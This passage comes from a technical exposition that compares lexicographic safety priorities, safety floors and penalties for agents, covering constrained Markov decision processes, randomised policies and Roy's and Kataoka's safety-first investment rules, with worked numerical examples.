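Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with others that maximise reward under a constraint. In a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but never earned reward. Two others were about as safe as the better constrained agents and earned more. In a simulation of a busy road junction, every agent had about as many collisions as one that acted at random, but the lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. This follows from the priority, since payoffs decide when no action seems safer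 than another. Skalse and colleagues describe it as failing gracefully, but a designer might prefer that a car stay parked if it can't avoid collisions.

### A safety floor

A more familiar way to weaken the priority is to maximise performance subject to a minimum safety level. The example of the firm that risks a fraction x of its capital, earning 10x and going bankrupt with probability 0.01x², shows how this differs from the other methods.

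| Method | x | Payoff | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety floor of 0.999 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, M = 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty, M = 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

A penalty of about 1,581 would lead to the same choice as the floor. But if all ordinary payoffs double, the firm facing that penalty puts 0.632 of its capital at risk, with a 0.4 per cent chance of bankruptcy, while under the floor the firm still risks 0.316. The floor has payoff-scale invariance because it involves no trade-off between safety and payoffs. This can be a disadvantage, because if payoffs shrank to a thousandth of their size, the firm would still accept the full 0.1 per cent risk of bankruptcy for a payoff of only 0.00316.

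In Shakerinava and colleagues' path-planning problem, a safety floor that allows no risk gives the same path as the lexicographic rule, and one that allows some risk can give the shorter path through the unsafe region. In other problems, a floor can be too high for any strategy to meet. Skalse and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer lexicographic learning when the designer doesn't know how much safety is attainable.

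A small change to the evaluation avoids the problem. Let V = s for strategies below the floor and V = 1 + σ(u) for those that meet it. V then ranks strategies below the floor only by safety and the rest only by performance. The best performer among the strategies that meet the floor scores highest, or the safest strategy if none meets it. V is real-valued, has payoff-scale invariance, and jumps only at the floor.

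Another option is to set the floor relative to the safest available strategy. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein do this in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, for agents that must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Their agent first finds the lowest possible expected cost on the most important criterion. It then minimises the next cost while staying within a fixed slack of that result, and continues down the list. The constraints can always be met, because the strategy found at each step already satisfies the constraints for the next. However, with three costs, extra slack on the first can make the third worse, because it can lower the best value of the second and so tighten the limit on it.

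### Randomising and the starting state

Researchers call a sequential problem with such limits a constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within set limits. The best policy may have to randomise, and Shakerinava and colleagues point out that it may also depend on where the agent starts.

Suppose only B and C are available and the floor is 0.995. B is below the floor, with s = 0.99, and C is above it, with s = 0.999. If the agent plays B with probability r and C otherwise, its safety level is 0.999 − 0.009r, which meets the floor as long as r is at most 4/9. At r = 4/9, performance is about 8.33, compared with 7 for C alone. The agent therefore ranks this mixture above both B and C. An agent that maximises expected utility never does this, so constrained processes violate independence as well as continuity.

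Slack has the same effect. In an example from Miura and colleagues, one route to the goal costs 0 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, and another costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the agent should take the second route with probability 0.3, which lowers its expected cost on the second criterion to 0.7. Without randomising, it must take the first route, and that cost is 1. A designer may still want a policy that doesn't randomise because it is easier to understand. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no fast method can work in general unless P = NP.

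The starting state matters because the limit applies to the total risk of a run. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and a profitable shortcut at a bridge carries a 1 per cent risk of failure. An agent that starts at the bridge can take the shortcut. An agent that had to accept a 0.6 per cent risk to get there has only about 0.4 per cent left, so it can take the shortcut with a probability of at most about 0.40. The two agents have the same options at the bridge, but their best policies differ. With a fixed penalty, an agent would weigh the extra payoff against the extra risk at the bridge and make the same choice wherever it had started.

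This also creates a problem for an agent that replans as it goes. If the second agent reaches the bridge safely and applies the 1 per cent limit afresh, it will take the shortcut for certain. Its total risk, measured from the start, is then about 1.59 per cent. To keep to the original limit, it has to remember how much risk it has already taken, even though that danger has passed.

### Roy's and Kataoka's rules

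Investors have their own versions of these rules. Roy's safety-first rule fixes a level of return that counts as a disaster. Shinji Kataoka's 1963 rule instead fixes the probability of falling below the level, for example at 5 per cent, and maximises the level. A safety floor fixes both and maximises the average return.

If returns are normally distributed and a loss of more than 10 counts as a disaster, the three rules each lead to a different portfolio.

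| Portfolio | Average return | Standard deviation | Chance of disaster | Level with a 5% chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 5 | 0.26% | −4.2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 0.38% | −3.9 |
| Bold | 8 | 10 | 3.6% | −8.4 |

Roy's rule picks the cautious portfolio, which has the lowest chance of disaster. Kataoka's rule picks the balanced one, whose level of −3.9 is the highest of the three. With a floor that allows a 5 per cent chance of disaster, all three portfolios are acceptable, and the bold one is chosen because it has the highest average.

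Under Roy's rule, an analyst who changes the units of return must also convert the disaster level. Kataoka's rule needs no such conversion, because its score is itself a return and changes units with the other returns.

If failure is permanent and worse than any ordinary payoff, Kataoka's rule acts much like a safety floor. Suppose strategies A to D always deliver their performance unless they fail, and the fixed probability is 0.5 per cent. B fails 1 per cent of the time, so it can guarantee nothing better than failure. A, C and D guarantee 5, 7 and 10, so the rule picks D. At a fixed probability of 0.05 per cent, all four strategies fail too often, and the rule ranks them equal. Roy's rule, applied to the probability of failure, still ranks A and C ahead of D, and D ahead of B.
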